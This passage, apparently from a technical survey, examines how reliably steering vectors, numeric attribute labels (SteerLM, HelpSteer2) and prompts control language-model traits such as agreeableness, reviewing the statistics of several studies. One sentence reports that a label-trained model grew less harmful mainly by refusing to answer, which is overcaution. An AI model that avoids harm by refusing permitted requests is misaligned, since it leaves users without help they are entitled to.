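The slope depended partly on whether the trait-showing answer was labelled A or B and, in some datasets, on whether it was "Yes" or "No". For example, if the slope is 2.5 when the trait-showing answer is B and −0.5 when it is A, a dataset with equal numbers of each has an average slope of 1, but steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half the prompts.

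Language models' known preference for certain answer letters wouldn't cause this problem by itself. A constant preference for B shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every α, so it doesn't change the slope. Tan and colleagues also randomised the letters when they made the vectors, so that the trait-showing answer was A about as often as B, but the bias persisted, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. The answer format explained a large part of the variation in slopes in some datasets, while most of the variation remained unexplained in others.

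Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested 36 such datasets on the same Llama model with a coefficient of 1 (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, and on 3% to 50% of the prompts in individual datasets. Even in the six datasets that responded best, the logit difference moved the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts, depending on how the vector was made. The average logit difference in those six datasets rose by 2.1 to 3.2, which multiplies the odds of the trait-showing answer by 8 to 23.

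These counts include every drop, however small, so steering may have barely affected some of the prompts counted as reversed. Both studies also measured only the choice between two answers, in chat models that are several generations old. The share of reversals could be quite different in a current model's open-ended replies.

### Why one shift doesn't fit every prompt

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer thesis on the same experiments, looks for the cause in the examples used to make each vector. Each pair of examples has an activation difference Δᵢ, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences, so it may not resemble the individual ones.

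If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average difference is (3, 0), which is close to both. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0), which is 72° away from each. Adding this vector gives both prompts the +1 they need in the first coordinate, but one also needs +3 in the second coordinate and the other needs −3. No coefficient can supply both, because steering adds the same shift to every prompt.

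The thesis measures *directional agreement* as the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Agreement is 0.95 in the first example and 0.32 in the second. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement correlated with larger average effects and fewer reversals, both statistically significantly.

Differences that point in different directions also partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, so it would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Under the same assumption, one constant shift accounts for about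 25% of the squared length of the differences in the most steerable datasets and less than about 6% in the least steerable.

Some of the remaining variation probably doesn't matter. The thesis recorded activations at the answer letter, so each difference includes the contrast between A and B (or "Yes" and "No") as well as the contrast between showing the trait and not showing it. The contrast between answer labels changes sign whenever the answers swap places, so it mostly cancels in the average but still lowers the agreement. This may be why agreement was modest even where steering worked.

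The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. The thesis projects each activation onto the line through the two group means and calculates

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean positions of the two groups on this line and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap a lot. Datasets with a higher d′ also had larger effects and fewer reversals.

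The thesis found other directions that completely separated the two groups, even in datasets where steering worked badly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each dataset had 1,000 activations in a 4,096-dimensional space, and when there are more dimensions than points, some direction almost always separates any two groups.

The thesis concludes that vectors fail mainly because of their direction rather than their strength. The lengths of the individual differences varied by a similar proportion in steerable and unsteerable datasets, so a mismatch in length couldn't explain why some datasets did worse. The reversals fit this conclusion, since no positive coefficient fixes a negative slope. But the length of a difference doesn't show how far a prompt starts from the point where the model changes its answer. Two of the invented prompts above have identical slopes but need very different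 coefficients. The wrong strength could therefore still explain why many prompts move the right way but not far enough, which is why some methods adapt the strength to each input.

### Better examples do not cure it

If inconsistent differences cause the reversals, making the differences more consistent should reduce them. The thesis in effect tested this by making vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Some prompts added an instruction to show or avoid the trait, some added five worked examples, and some left out the answer letter at the end.

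Instructions and worked examples made the differences much more consistent with one another. With instructions and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full set. Yet steering was no more reliable. All seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that raised the average, and none was clearly the best. The share of prompts on which steering had the opposite effect stayed between 29% and 43%.

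Directional agreement predicts which *datasets* will steer well when the vectors are made in the same way, but raising the agreement doesn't necessarily improve a vector. One likely reason is that every pair shares the same two instructions. The differences then point in similar directions because they reflect the contrast between the instructions, whether or not that contrast is the one needed for each test question. The thesis describes its findings as correlations and suggests that agreement and steerability may both depend on whether the model represents the behaviour in a consistent, linear way.

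More examples of the same kind are unlikely to help either. For most datasets, a steering vector made from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500.

The seven vectors for a dataset often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, but not on the same prompts. For some pairs of vectors, the effects on individual prompts were negatively correlated. Whether steering backfires therefore depends on both the prompt and the vector, and one agreeableness vector may have the reverse of its intended effect on a prompt where another works as intended.

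### Predicting success before steering

A full sweep for one trait can take hours, so a test that rejects ineffective vectors in advance would be useful. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes one based on the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer to token probabilities as though that layer were the last. Billa counts how often the most likely token is already the correct answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of".

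Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, on five models. A concept's best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers were close to zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 or higher in three of the models, but about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B.

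Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to recover the answer from each layer, and uses the two measures together to distinguish three situations:

- **The network can't recover the answer.** The layer doesn't yet represent the concept, and no steering method will work there.
- **The network can recover it, but the logit lens can't.** The concept is present in a form that doesn't line up with the model's output. Adding a difference of means has little effect, though a nonlinear method might work.
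- **The logit lens can recover it.** Ordinary steering usually works.

A classifier's high accuracy at a layer can wrongly suggest that steering will work there. Billa trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. In the same model, a vector meant to replace London with Paris had no effect at the middle layer, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

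Two concepts had moderate logit-lens accuracy but barely responded to steering. For odd and even numbers, the steering vector didn't point towards the word "odd", which ranked 13,440th among the tokens it promoted. For gender, the vector did point towards "she", but Billa argues that the word had little room to increase because its probability was already about 0.4. This is hard to accept, because a probability of 0.4 can still more than double, and it is near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where a given increase in the logit should have close to its largest effect.

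It isn't clear how far the test applies to agreeableness, which has no single correct token to look for, as a capital city does. The prediction also depended on comparing similar tasks. Across tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant, and character traits differ from one another at least as much as those tasks. Billa demonstrated steering on only one behaviour, refusal, and it worked at the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, where steering had failed for facts.

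*Look Before You Steer* tries to predict how strongly a vector must be applied, rather than whether it works. Each vector is a single feature from a sparse autoencoder's large dictionary, a direction that a developer can add to the residual stream like any other steering vector. For each feature related to refusal, the study found the smallest coefficient on a fixed list that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points across a set of 100 prompts.

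Features needed smaller coefficients when many others in the dictionary pointed in similar directions. The correlation between this crowding and the required coefficient was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. A plausible reason is that pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours. The neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of hard-to-steer features.

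This helps to rank features but not to set a coefficient. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in coefficient size, partly because most features reached the threshold at one of a few values on the list. In Qwen3 8B, crowding didn't even rank the features that responded. The automatic refusal detector missed more than 40% of refusals in a check of 160 replies. The study covers only refusal.

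### Do the results on separation conflict?

Bas and Novak found a near-zero correlation between separation and success, in apparent conflict with the thesis, but the two studies used different measures of both separation and success.

The thesis uses d′, which divides the distance between the two groups' means by their spread, while Bas and Novak used the raw difference between the means. If two traits have the same raw difference of 4, but standard deviations of 1 and 8, d′ is 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in the trait scores of the example texts.

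The measures of success also differ. The thesis uses the change caused by steering, while Bas and Novak use the mean trait score after steering. If a trait scores 85 both before and after steering, it counts as a strong success on their measure but a failure on the thesis's. Their scores also come from open-ended text, which strong steering can make incoherent, a problem that doesn't arise when the model chooses between two answers.

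Across 50 behaviours, raw separation and the final trait score had a correlation of −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. Raw separation is therefore not a strong predictor of the final score, and is a poor basis for choosing a coefficient. This result doesn't refute the finding about d′, which would have to be tested on open-ended replies with the unsteered score subtracted.

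These geometric measures rank datasets, concepts or features by their average response to steering, but none of them predicts which individual prompts will move the wrong way. The answer format that Tan and colleagues identified does help predict those prompts, but only for multiple-choice questions.

### Using a vector on another task

Developers usually make a vector from one set of prompts and use it on others. Tan and colleagues tested a mild change in prompts by adding a sentence such as "You are a sycophant" or "You are not a sycophant" to the system prompt or to the question. Datasets that were easy to steer without the sentence were mostly still easy to steer with it, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average steering effect was smaller with the added sentence, especially in Qwen.

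Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. This is inconvenient because developers often steer a model when it doesn't behave as they want.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tested whether steering settings chosen on one task work on others. It made vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, chose each layer and coefficient using short questions such as how to get better at public speaking, and then used the same settings to steer summaries and emails. Many styles were much weaker there than in answers to the short questions, particularly in summaries. In both models, addressing the reader as "you" and organising the text under headings transferred badly.

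This is consistent with the high correlations in the earlier study, which added a sentence to the prompt but kept the two-choice question. Moving from short answers to summaries changes the kind of text the model writes. A high rank correlation also shows only that the same datasets remain the easiest to steer, even if the effect shrinks on all of them.

Some of the measured loss may not come from the vectors. The researchers picked the settings that scored highest on the short questions, so scores were likely to drop somewhat on other tasks. The judges and scales also differed, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring the short answers from 0 to 100 and GPT-4o scoring the summaries and emails from −2 to 2.

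Steering sometimes worked better in the writing task, where the model had to summarise forum posts, than on the short questions. Tweet style was among the ten least successful styles on the short questions in both models, but it came through much more strongly in the summaries. The style may suit a summary of a forum post better than an answer to a question about the benefits of exercise. A developer who had tested the tweet vector only on short questions would have discarded it.

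## What a model learns from numeric trait labels

A label such as `agreeableness:60` uses the same scale as the trait score, unlike a steering coefficient. Whether a response to that label scores 60 depends mostly on the labelled responses the model was trained on.

### When a request for 60 produces 60

*HelpSteer2* uses Bayes' rule to split the probability of a response y, given a prompt x and a label a, into two factors:

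p(y | x, a) ∝ p(y | x) p(a | x, y).

The first factor is how common the response is among all responses to the prompt, and the second is how likely that response is to get label a. A label therefore reweights the responses that the model would give without a label.

Suppose every label exactly equals the trait score of its response. The second factor is then 1 for responses that score a and 0 for all others. The model produces only responses that score a, so their mean score is a and control is perfectly calibrated. This also requires training responses at the requested level for every prompt and a model that fits the distribution perfectly.

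Real raters make mistakes. Here is an invented set of replies to the question about painting a kitchen bright orange:

| Reply | Trait score | Share without a label | Chance of label 60 | Share at label 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat no | 10 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild doubts | 40 | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Cautious yes | 60 | 40% | 50% | 74% |
| Gushing yes | 95 | 10% | 10% | 4% |

The last column is the product of the two columns before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The mean score at label 60 is 57, which is close to the label. Cautious replies are four times as common as gushing ones, so if raters give the label 95 to 60% of the gushing replies and 10% of the cautious ones, cautious replies make up 40% of what the model produces at that label, and the mean score is only 81.

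### Noisy ratings pull requests towards the average

This shortfall follows a simple rule if trait scores and rating errors both have a normal distribution. Suppose the true scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and each label adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 15. The mean true score among responses labelled a is

50 + k(a − 50), where k = 15²/(15² + 15²) = 0.5.

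Responses labeled 90 for agreeableness are mostly agreeable responses that also happened to get a generous rating, so a request for 90 produces 70. A request for 10 produces 30. The relationship between requested and produced agreeableness is linear, but its slope is 0.5 instead of 1. A developer can get 60 by requesting 70, but would have to request 130 to get 90.

The pull is towards the average for the particular prompt. If the replies to one question average 30 and those to another average 70, with the same spread and error as before, a request for 90 produces 60 on the first question and 80 on the second, so no single correction works for both.

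Averaging several ratings per response reduces the error in the labels. With three independent ratings, the error variance falls from 225 to 75, the slope rises to 0.75, and requesting 90 produces 80. *HelpSteer2* collected at least three ratings per response and measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that works much like a correlation between two raters. In the example above, that correlation is 0.5, the same as the slope, so agreement roughly predicts the slope when each label comes from one rater. In the final dataset, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both complexity and coherence. These figures somewhat overstate how well raters agreed, because the researchers kept only the three closest ratings when a response had more, and dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still disagreed too much about helpfulness.

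### Conditioning on luck

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn rewards. In *return-conditioned learning*, a model trains on records of past behaviour, each labelled with its total reward, or *return*. The developer then requests a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that a model trained this way can repeat actions that earned high returns only by luck.

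Their simplest example has three actions, which appear equally often in the records. The first always returns 1, the second is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never returns 1. Two-thirds of the records with a return of 1 therefore come from the first action and one-third from the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies this mix, so its average return is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions.

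A generous rating is luck in the same sense, since the model doesn't control who rates its text. When labels cover whole conversations, the user's behavior is another source of luck. A friendly user may raise a conversation's agreeableness score, but giving the model a high label won't make the next user friendly.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target only if events outside the model's control are as likely in the records that reached the target as in the records overall. They therefore group the records so that a record's group doesn't depend on chance events, and label each record with its group's average return. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a model conditioned on ordinary returns won at most about 60% of its games. With the averaged labels, changing the requested return could set the win rate anywhere from 30% to 80%.

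The equivalent for traits is to label each response with the average rating many raters would give it. The rating errors then cancel, and responses labelled 70 do average 70. Most developers can't afford many raters per response, but they can train a model to predict the average.

### The four steps of SteerLM

SteerLM uses a predictor of this kind. Dong and colleagues first trained a language model to read a prompt and a response and write the attribute labels, using volunteers' ratings from Open Assistant, a collection of 48,800 conversations. This *attribute predictor* then relabelled the Open Assistant responses and labelled 348,600 conversations from another dataset that had no attribute ratings. Finally, they trained a new copy of the base model on the responses, with the predicted labels placed before each one.

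The fourth step is *bootstrapping*. The conditioned model answers the training prompts with quality set to 9, the maximum, and the other attributes set to combinations that occur in the training data. The predictor scores these answers, and the model trains on them with the predicted labels instead of the requested ones. If a request for quality 9 produces an answer that the predictor scores as 6, the model trains on that answer as a 6. This is a sensible way to correct a miscalibrated control, but SteerLM applies it only to requests for the highest quality.

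Dong and colleagues wanted the predictor to smooth out careless ratings and differences in strictness between volunteers. They tested each step by having GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions and comparing the total with ChatGPT 3.5's. Their model reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score when trained without labels and 96.2% when trained with the volunteers' labels. Further training on the best responses raised this to 98.1%, and switching to predicted labels raised it to 102.7%. Bootstrapping added only half a percentage point, so Wang and colleagues later left it out of their version.

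The original predictor doesn't completely remove luck, though, because it uses the most probable digit for each label instead of the average. If it gives a response a 60% chance of a humor rating of 0, a 20% chance of 5 and a 20% chance of 9, the label is 0, although the expected rating is 2.8. Wang and colleagues replaced this predictor with a regression model, which outputs a single number for each attribute, and found that it worked better.

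If the text doesn't reveal everything that affects the ratings, even an ideal predictor's predictions cluster more tightly around the average than the ratings do. Extreme labels become more accurate but also rarer.

### Rare, missing and out-of-range labels

Some trait scores never occur for some prompts. For example, simple factual questions leave so little room for agreeableness that the training data may contain no responses to them labelled `agreeableness:95`. Bayes' rule then can't be used to reweight the responses, and the model's output depends on how it generalises from other prompts.

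The theory of return-conditioned learning shows how rarity makes other errors worse. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, consider a model with unlimited data. If a fraction α of the records reached the requested return, the model's average return falls short of the request by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²,

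where H is the number of steps and ε is the largest chance at any step that the outcome differs from the usual one. Rewards run from 0 to 1 per step. The theorem also assumes that the request is updated along the way to subtract rewards already earned.

We can apply this limit to a single response by treating the whole response as one step and its trait score, divided by 100, as the reward. If the scores are exact, ε is 0 and there is no shortfall, provided that some responses reached the requested score. If 1% of scores are wrong, the shortfall can be up to 4 points out of 100 when half the responses reach the requested score, and up to 22 points when only 5% do.

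Limited data make rare labels even harder. A second theorem in the same paper covers imperfectly trained models, and its limit on the shortfall also grows in proportion to 1/α. This is because training minimises the average loss, so if one response in a thousand has the highest label, a model can get all of those responses badly wrong with almost no effect on the average.

Long tasks can make high returns extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which learning to choose the better first action takes about 10^(H/2) records for a task of H steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. The problem also appeared when they trained models to move a point across a plane towards a goal. With a penalty zone around the goal, hardly any recorded paths had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually as the point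 neared the goal, the same methods worked well, because the models could learn the right direction from poorer paths too.

This gives some hope for trait labels, since a model can learn something about writing a reply that scores 90 from one that scores 70. But labels can be very unevenly spread. Wang and colleagues report that humor ratings in Open Assistant average 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.85, so a rating of 4 is almost four standard deviations above the mean. In *HelpSteer2*, by contrast, coherence averages 3.64 and incoherent examples are scarce.

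A model has to extrapolate when it gets a label beyond the training range, such as `agreeableness:130`. It might continue the trend, treat 130 like 100, or produce something unrelated. But a developer with noisy labels needs a label like this to reach an actual agreeableness of 90.

### What else changes with the label

A model trained on numeric trait labels learns what responses with each label are like in every respect, including features the raters did not mean to reward. If agreeable responses in the training data are also longer, a higher agreeableness label produces longer replies.

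In the HelpSteer data, helpfulness ratings correlate weakly with response length (correlation of 0.20). If the relationship is linear, responses rated 4 for helpfulness are about 100 characters longer than the average of 497 characters. A perfectly trained model would reproduce this difference even if the extra words had no value.

Labelling the confounder separately partly solves this problem. If every example also has a verbosity label, the model can use that label to predict length, and a developer can raise helpfulness while holding verbosity fixed. Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving out one label at a time during training. Without verbosity labels, the average response shrank from 1,193 characters to 1,022. Leaving out any of the other four labels also shortened responses, but by less, so the verbosity label has the largest effect on length, but not the only one.

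Labeling two traits separately can't teach a model combinations that rarely occur in its training data. In *HelpSteer2*, ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. Very few responses can be rated high on one and low on the other, so the model has almost no examples of how to change one without the other.

### Digits are tokens

In a label such as `agreeableness:7`, the digit is a token with its own vector, and the training method doesn't force the model's response to 7 to fall between its responses to 6 and 8 in agreeableness. If the model gets the order right, that is because the labelled responses are in the right order or because it learned something about numbers in pretraining. A model can instead receive the level as a continuous number through a small added network, which makes it easier for nearby levels to have similar effects.

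Training also does little to make the model distinguish neighbouring labels. A label with ten levels can reduce the average total loss on a response by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. If a 300-token response has a loss of about 1 per token, ignoring the label would raise the loss by less than 1%. If 6 and 7 together account for 10% of the labels, treating them as the same label would raise the average loss per response by at most 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

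Even this small benefit shrinks when the surrounding text already reveals the trait. *Steerable by Design* shows that a control signal can lower the loss only by the amount of information it adds to the preceding text. If the first sentence of a reply is gushing, the model can predict without the label that the rest will be too. The researchers therefore spliced together pieces of different training documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next, so the model had to rely more on the control signal.

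Labels written in words may work better than numeric ones. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to sort a model's replies into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". They trained one version of a 2.8-billion-parameter model with these phrases as labels, and another with SteerLM-style strings such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`. They repeatedly had each version generate replies conditioned on the best label, then trained it on those replies.

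Phrase labels raised the share of harmless and very helpful replies by 49% and cut the share of harmful ones by 50%. The model trained with numbers became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer. The phrases probably worked better because the model already associated them with certain kinds of text. But Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested only one small model on this task. They also requested only the best label, so their results don't show whether phrases give more even steps between levels.

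Attribute predictors also have trouble with digits. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of the correct digit. If the correct rating is 7 and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the remaining probability is on 6 or on 0. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) trains models to predict how people perceive images, and tries a loss that gives partial credit for nearby digits. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes numbers so that consecutive values share leading digits, which lets a model train on a range such as "at least 70". Both methods are for numbers that a model writes, so they could improve the labels but wouldn't directly help a conditioned model follow them.

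### Labels in pretraining

SteerLM adds labels only in fine-tuning, after the model has learned to predict text without them. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added them during pretraining, using models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens. They scored every sentence for toxicity with a classifier and put one of two control tokens before it, meaning "good" or "bad", depending on whether the score passed a threshold. When generating text, the model started from the "good" token.

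A model pretrained with control tokens produced text with a mean toxicity score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. The model still trained on toxic sentences, but it learned to associate them with a separate control token. Adding the control tokens only in a later fine-tuning stage reduced toxicity much less.

This is good evidence that labels can have a strong effect, but two labels give only two points on a response curve. The threshold also discards differences in degree, because a sentence that barely passes gets the same token as a completely harmless one. *Steerable by Design* extends the idea to 844 features of the text in its larger model. The developer can mark each feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified, but can't set its level.

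### The extra loss in SteerLM 2.0

In the original SteerLM training, only bootstrapping checks whether the model's own responses match the labels it receives. *HelpSteer2* introduced SteerLM 2.0, which adds another such check.

The method builds a target distribution from Bayes' rule. A model trained without labels gives p(y | x), and p(a | x, y) comes from a reward model that scores responses on the five HelpSteer attributes. The reward model gives only one score per attribute, so the method spreads each score over nearby labels with a bell-shaped curve. For a score of 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, the curve has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

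For each of 20,000 prompts, the original SteerLM model writes ten responses at the requested labels. Each response yᵢ gets a weight,

wᵢ = p(a | x, yᵢ) p(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | x, a),

where Q′ is its probability under the original SteerLM model. The division corrects for the fact that the original model produces some responses more often than others. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, training raises the probability of responses that have too small a share under the current model and lowers the probability of those with too large a share.

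For example, three responses might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having the requested label. If the original SteerLM model and the unlabelled model both produce the three equally often, these probabilities are also the responses' scaled weights. Each response starts with a one-third share, so training pushes the first response's share up strongly, the second's down slightly and the third's down strongly.

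This should bring responses closer to the requested labels, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because the target is still a mixture, as in the kitchen example. A response that scores 3 has some chance of being labeled 4, and if such responses are common, they make up part of the target distribution at label 4. So even a model that matched the target exactly could give responses less extreme than requested when asked for an extreme label.

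The experiments don't show how large this effect is. *HelpSteer2* notes that in theory the method should sample many combinations of labels, but it trained on only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. Two rounds raised the score on MT Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness scored out of 10, from 8.17 to 8.28. This is a small improvement in response quality at one setting, and it doesn't show whether asking for a helpfulness of 2 now produces a response with that level of helpfulness.

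### What the experiments measured between the extremes

Most of these researchers wanted to produce good assistants, so they set quality to its maximum in their main tests. Dong and colleagues used 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. Wang and colleagues set all the HelpSteer attributes to 4. *HelpSteer2* found that 2 worked better than 4 for complexity and verbosity, because its training responses were about three times as long as those in HelpSteer. The same number can therefore mean something different when the dataset changes.

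The most informative data on intermediate labels come from a small toxicity test in the original SteerLM paper. Dong and colleagues gave their model 100 prompts from attempts to provoke chatbots into inappropriate replies, and scored its replies from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier:

| Toxicity label | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity score | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.104 |

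The score rises at every step, so control is monotone at these four points, but it isn't linear. The first step accounts for 56% of the total increase and the last for only 19%. Going from the lowest label to the highest raises the score by just 0.04. Either the model rarely wrote very toxic text even at 9, or the classifier's scale differs greatly from the volunteers' ratings. Because the classifier and the volunteers used different scales, these results can't show whether the control is calibrated. With 100 prompts and no error bars, the small increase between 6 and 9 may not be reliable.

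Wang and colleagues turned up verbosity and complexity in their model and measured the text with fixed formulas. Raising verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 characters to 1,125. Raising complexity had a much weaker effect, increasing the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. They describe the rise in complexity as gradual but give only the two end values for each attribute, so how the text changed between them is unknown.

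None of these experiments tests whether the model has learned a scale or just separate categories. One test would be to leave every response labelled 5 out of the training data, then request a 5 and score the replies with the predictor that made the labels. If the model has learned a scale, the replies should score between those for 4 and 6. Requesting a 12 on a scale that ends at 9 would show whether the trend continues beyond the training range. A model that has learned only categories could be well calibrated at every label it trained on and still fail both tests.

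## How closely conditioned models reach a requested Big Five level

A developer who wants a model to have an agreeableness score of 60 can write the number in the prompt, or train a small network to turn it into vectors that the model receives along with the text. Most tests of these methods use the Big Five traits because psychologists have standard questionnaires for them. On those questionnaires, a trained system called FATE-5 typically scores about 10 points away from the requested level, but the evidence from conversation is much weaker.

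### Numbers and adjectives in a prompt

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues set a trait's level with pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". Four strengths on each side and a neutral midpoint give nine levels. The pairs extend a list of 70 by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. A psychometrician wrote new pairs for aspects of personality that Goldberg's list missed, for a total of 104, according to *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), which reuses the longer list.

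Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "very" put trait levels in order but don't fix the distance between them. The step from "talkative" to "very talkative" may be larger or smaller than the step from "a bit talkative" to "talkative", and the developer still has to decide which phrase corresponds to a requested level of 60.

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) puts the requested trait scores directly in the prompt. Its method, Big5-Scaler, describes people who score high on a trait and then adds a sentence such as "Your agreeableness score is 60 out of 100." The short version covers the five traits, and a longer one covers 30 narrower facets, such as trust and modesty. Neither version describes people with low or middling scores, so the model has to infer what those scores mean.

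To test the prompts, Cho and Cheong raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of 10, kept the other four at 50, and had each model fill in two questionnaires. For agreeableness, the correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was between 0.86 and 0.96 for every combination of three models, three prompts and two questionnaires. Llama 3 8B did worse on some other traits, and its results differed so much between questionnaires that a developer who had used only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about these prompts. With the short prompt, its correlation for openness was 0.49 on one questionnaire and −0.24 on the other. With the facet prompt, its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.70 on one and 0.03 on the other.

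Calibration was much worse than the correlations suggest. Cho and Cheong also gave the models random profiles in which all five traits varied. The RMSE between the requested and measured scores ranged from 17 to 39 points. In 25 of the 36 combinations of model, prompt and numerical scale, the RMSE averaged over the two questionnaires was above 28.9, the error a model would get by always scoring 50.

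Correlation ignores the slope and the height of the response curve, but the error depends on both. Suppose a request for r produces a score of 50 + d + b(r − 50), where b is the slope and d is how far the curve sits above the right level at the midpoint. If requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, then

RMSE = √(d² + 833(1 − b)²).

A control that maps requests from 0 to 100 onto scores from 50 to 100 has b = 0.5 and d = 25. Its RMSE is 28.9, no better than always producing 50, even though the correlation between requests and scores is 1. The random profiles were also a harder test because the other four traits no longer stayed at 50.

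Short prompts and a scale from 0 to 10 tended to work best. Phi-4 14B had the lowest average error, 20.9, when it used both. A developer who wants a level of 60 out of 100 may get closer by asking for 6 out of 10. The coarser scale loses little precision, since rounding to the nearest whole number moves a request by at most 5 points out of 100.

In one case, asking for more of a trait lowered its score. Cho and Cheong asked an older model, Alpaca 7B, for the maximum level of each trait. With the short prompt, its self-rated agreeableness rose from 3.56 to 4.03 out of 5, but its neuroticism fell from 3.01 to 2.73. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety and anger. That could explain a small rise in neuroticism, but not a fall below the unprompted score. In the sweeps on newer models, the correlations for neuroticism were all at least 0.83.

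The requested differences were hard to detect in conversation. Cho and Cheong had pairs of models with random profiles talk to each other and asked judge models which speaker showed more of a trait, or whether the two were equal. The judges were right 35% to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) sets a trait to a level from 1 to 5 in the prompt and lists adjectives for each level. For warmth, level 1 includes "mildly warm" and level 5 "extremely warm", so even the lowest level is warm. The paper tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash at levels 1, 3 and 5 on 16 traits from a different personality model, which are narrower than the Big Five. The models' self-ratings were mostly well below their unprompted ratings at level 1, close to them at level 3 and well above them at level 5. An earlier method, which describes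 somebody high in the trait but gives no level, had lowered Claude's self-rating on 11 of the 16 traits.

This test is very easy to pass, though. The prompt tells the model to operate at level 5 for warmth, then asks how often it cheers people up, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model could get a perfect result by repeating the number in its instructions. Chittem and colleagues also didn't test levels 2 and 4, so we can't tell from their results whether the five levels are evenly spaced.

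### A point between two embeddings

The vector that a model reads for a token is the token's *embedding*. Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, replaced the digits of a numeric request with a single vector that moves along a straight line. Training learns one embedding for the lowest level, e_low, and one for the highest, e_high. For a level c between c_min and c_max, the software appends this vector to the user's instruction:

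e(c) = (1 − t) e_low + t e_high, where t = (c − c_min)/(c_max − c_min).

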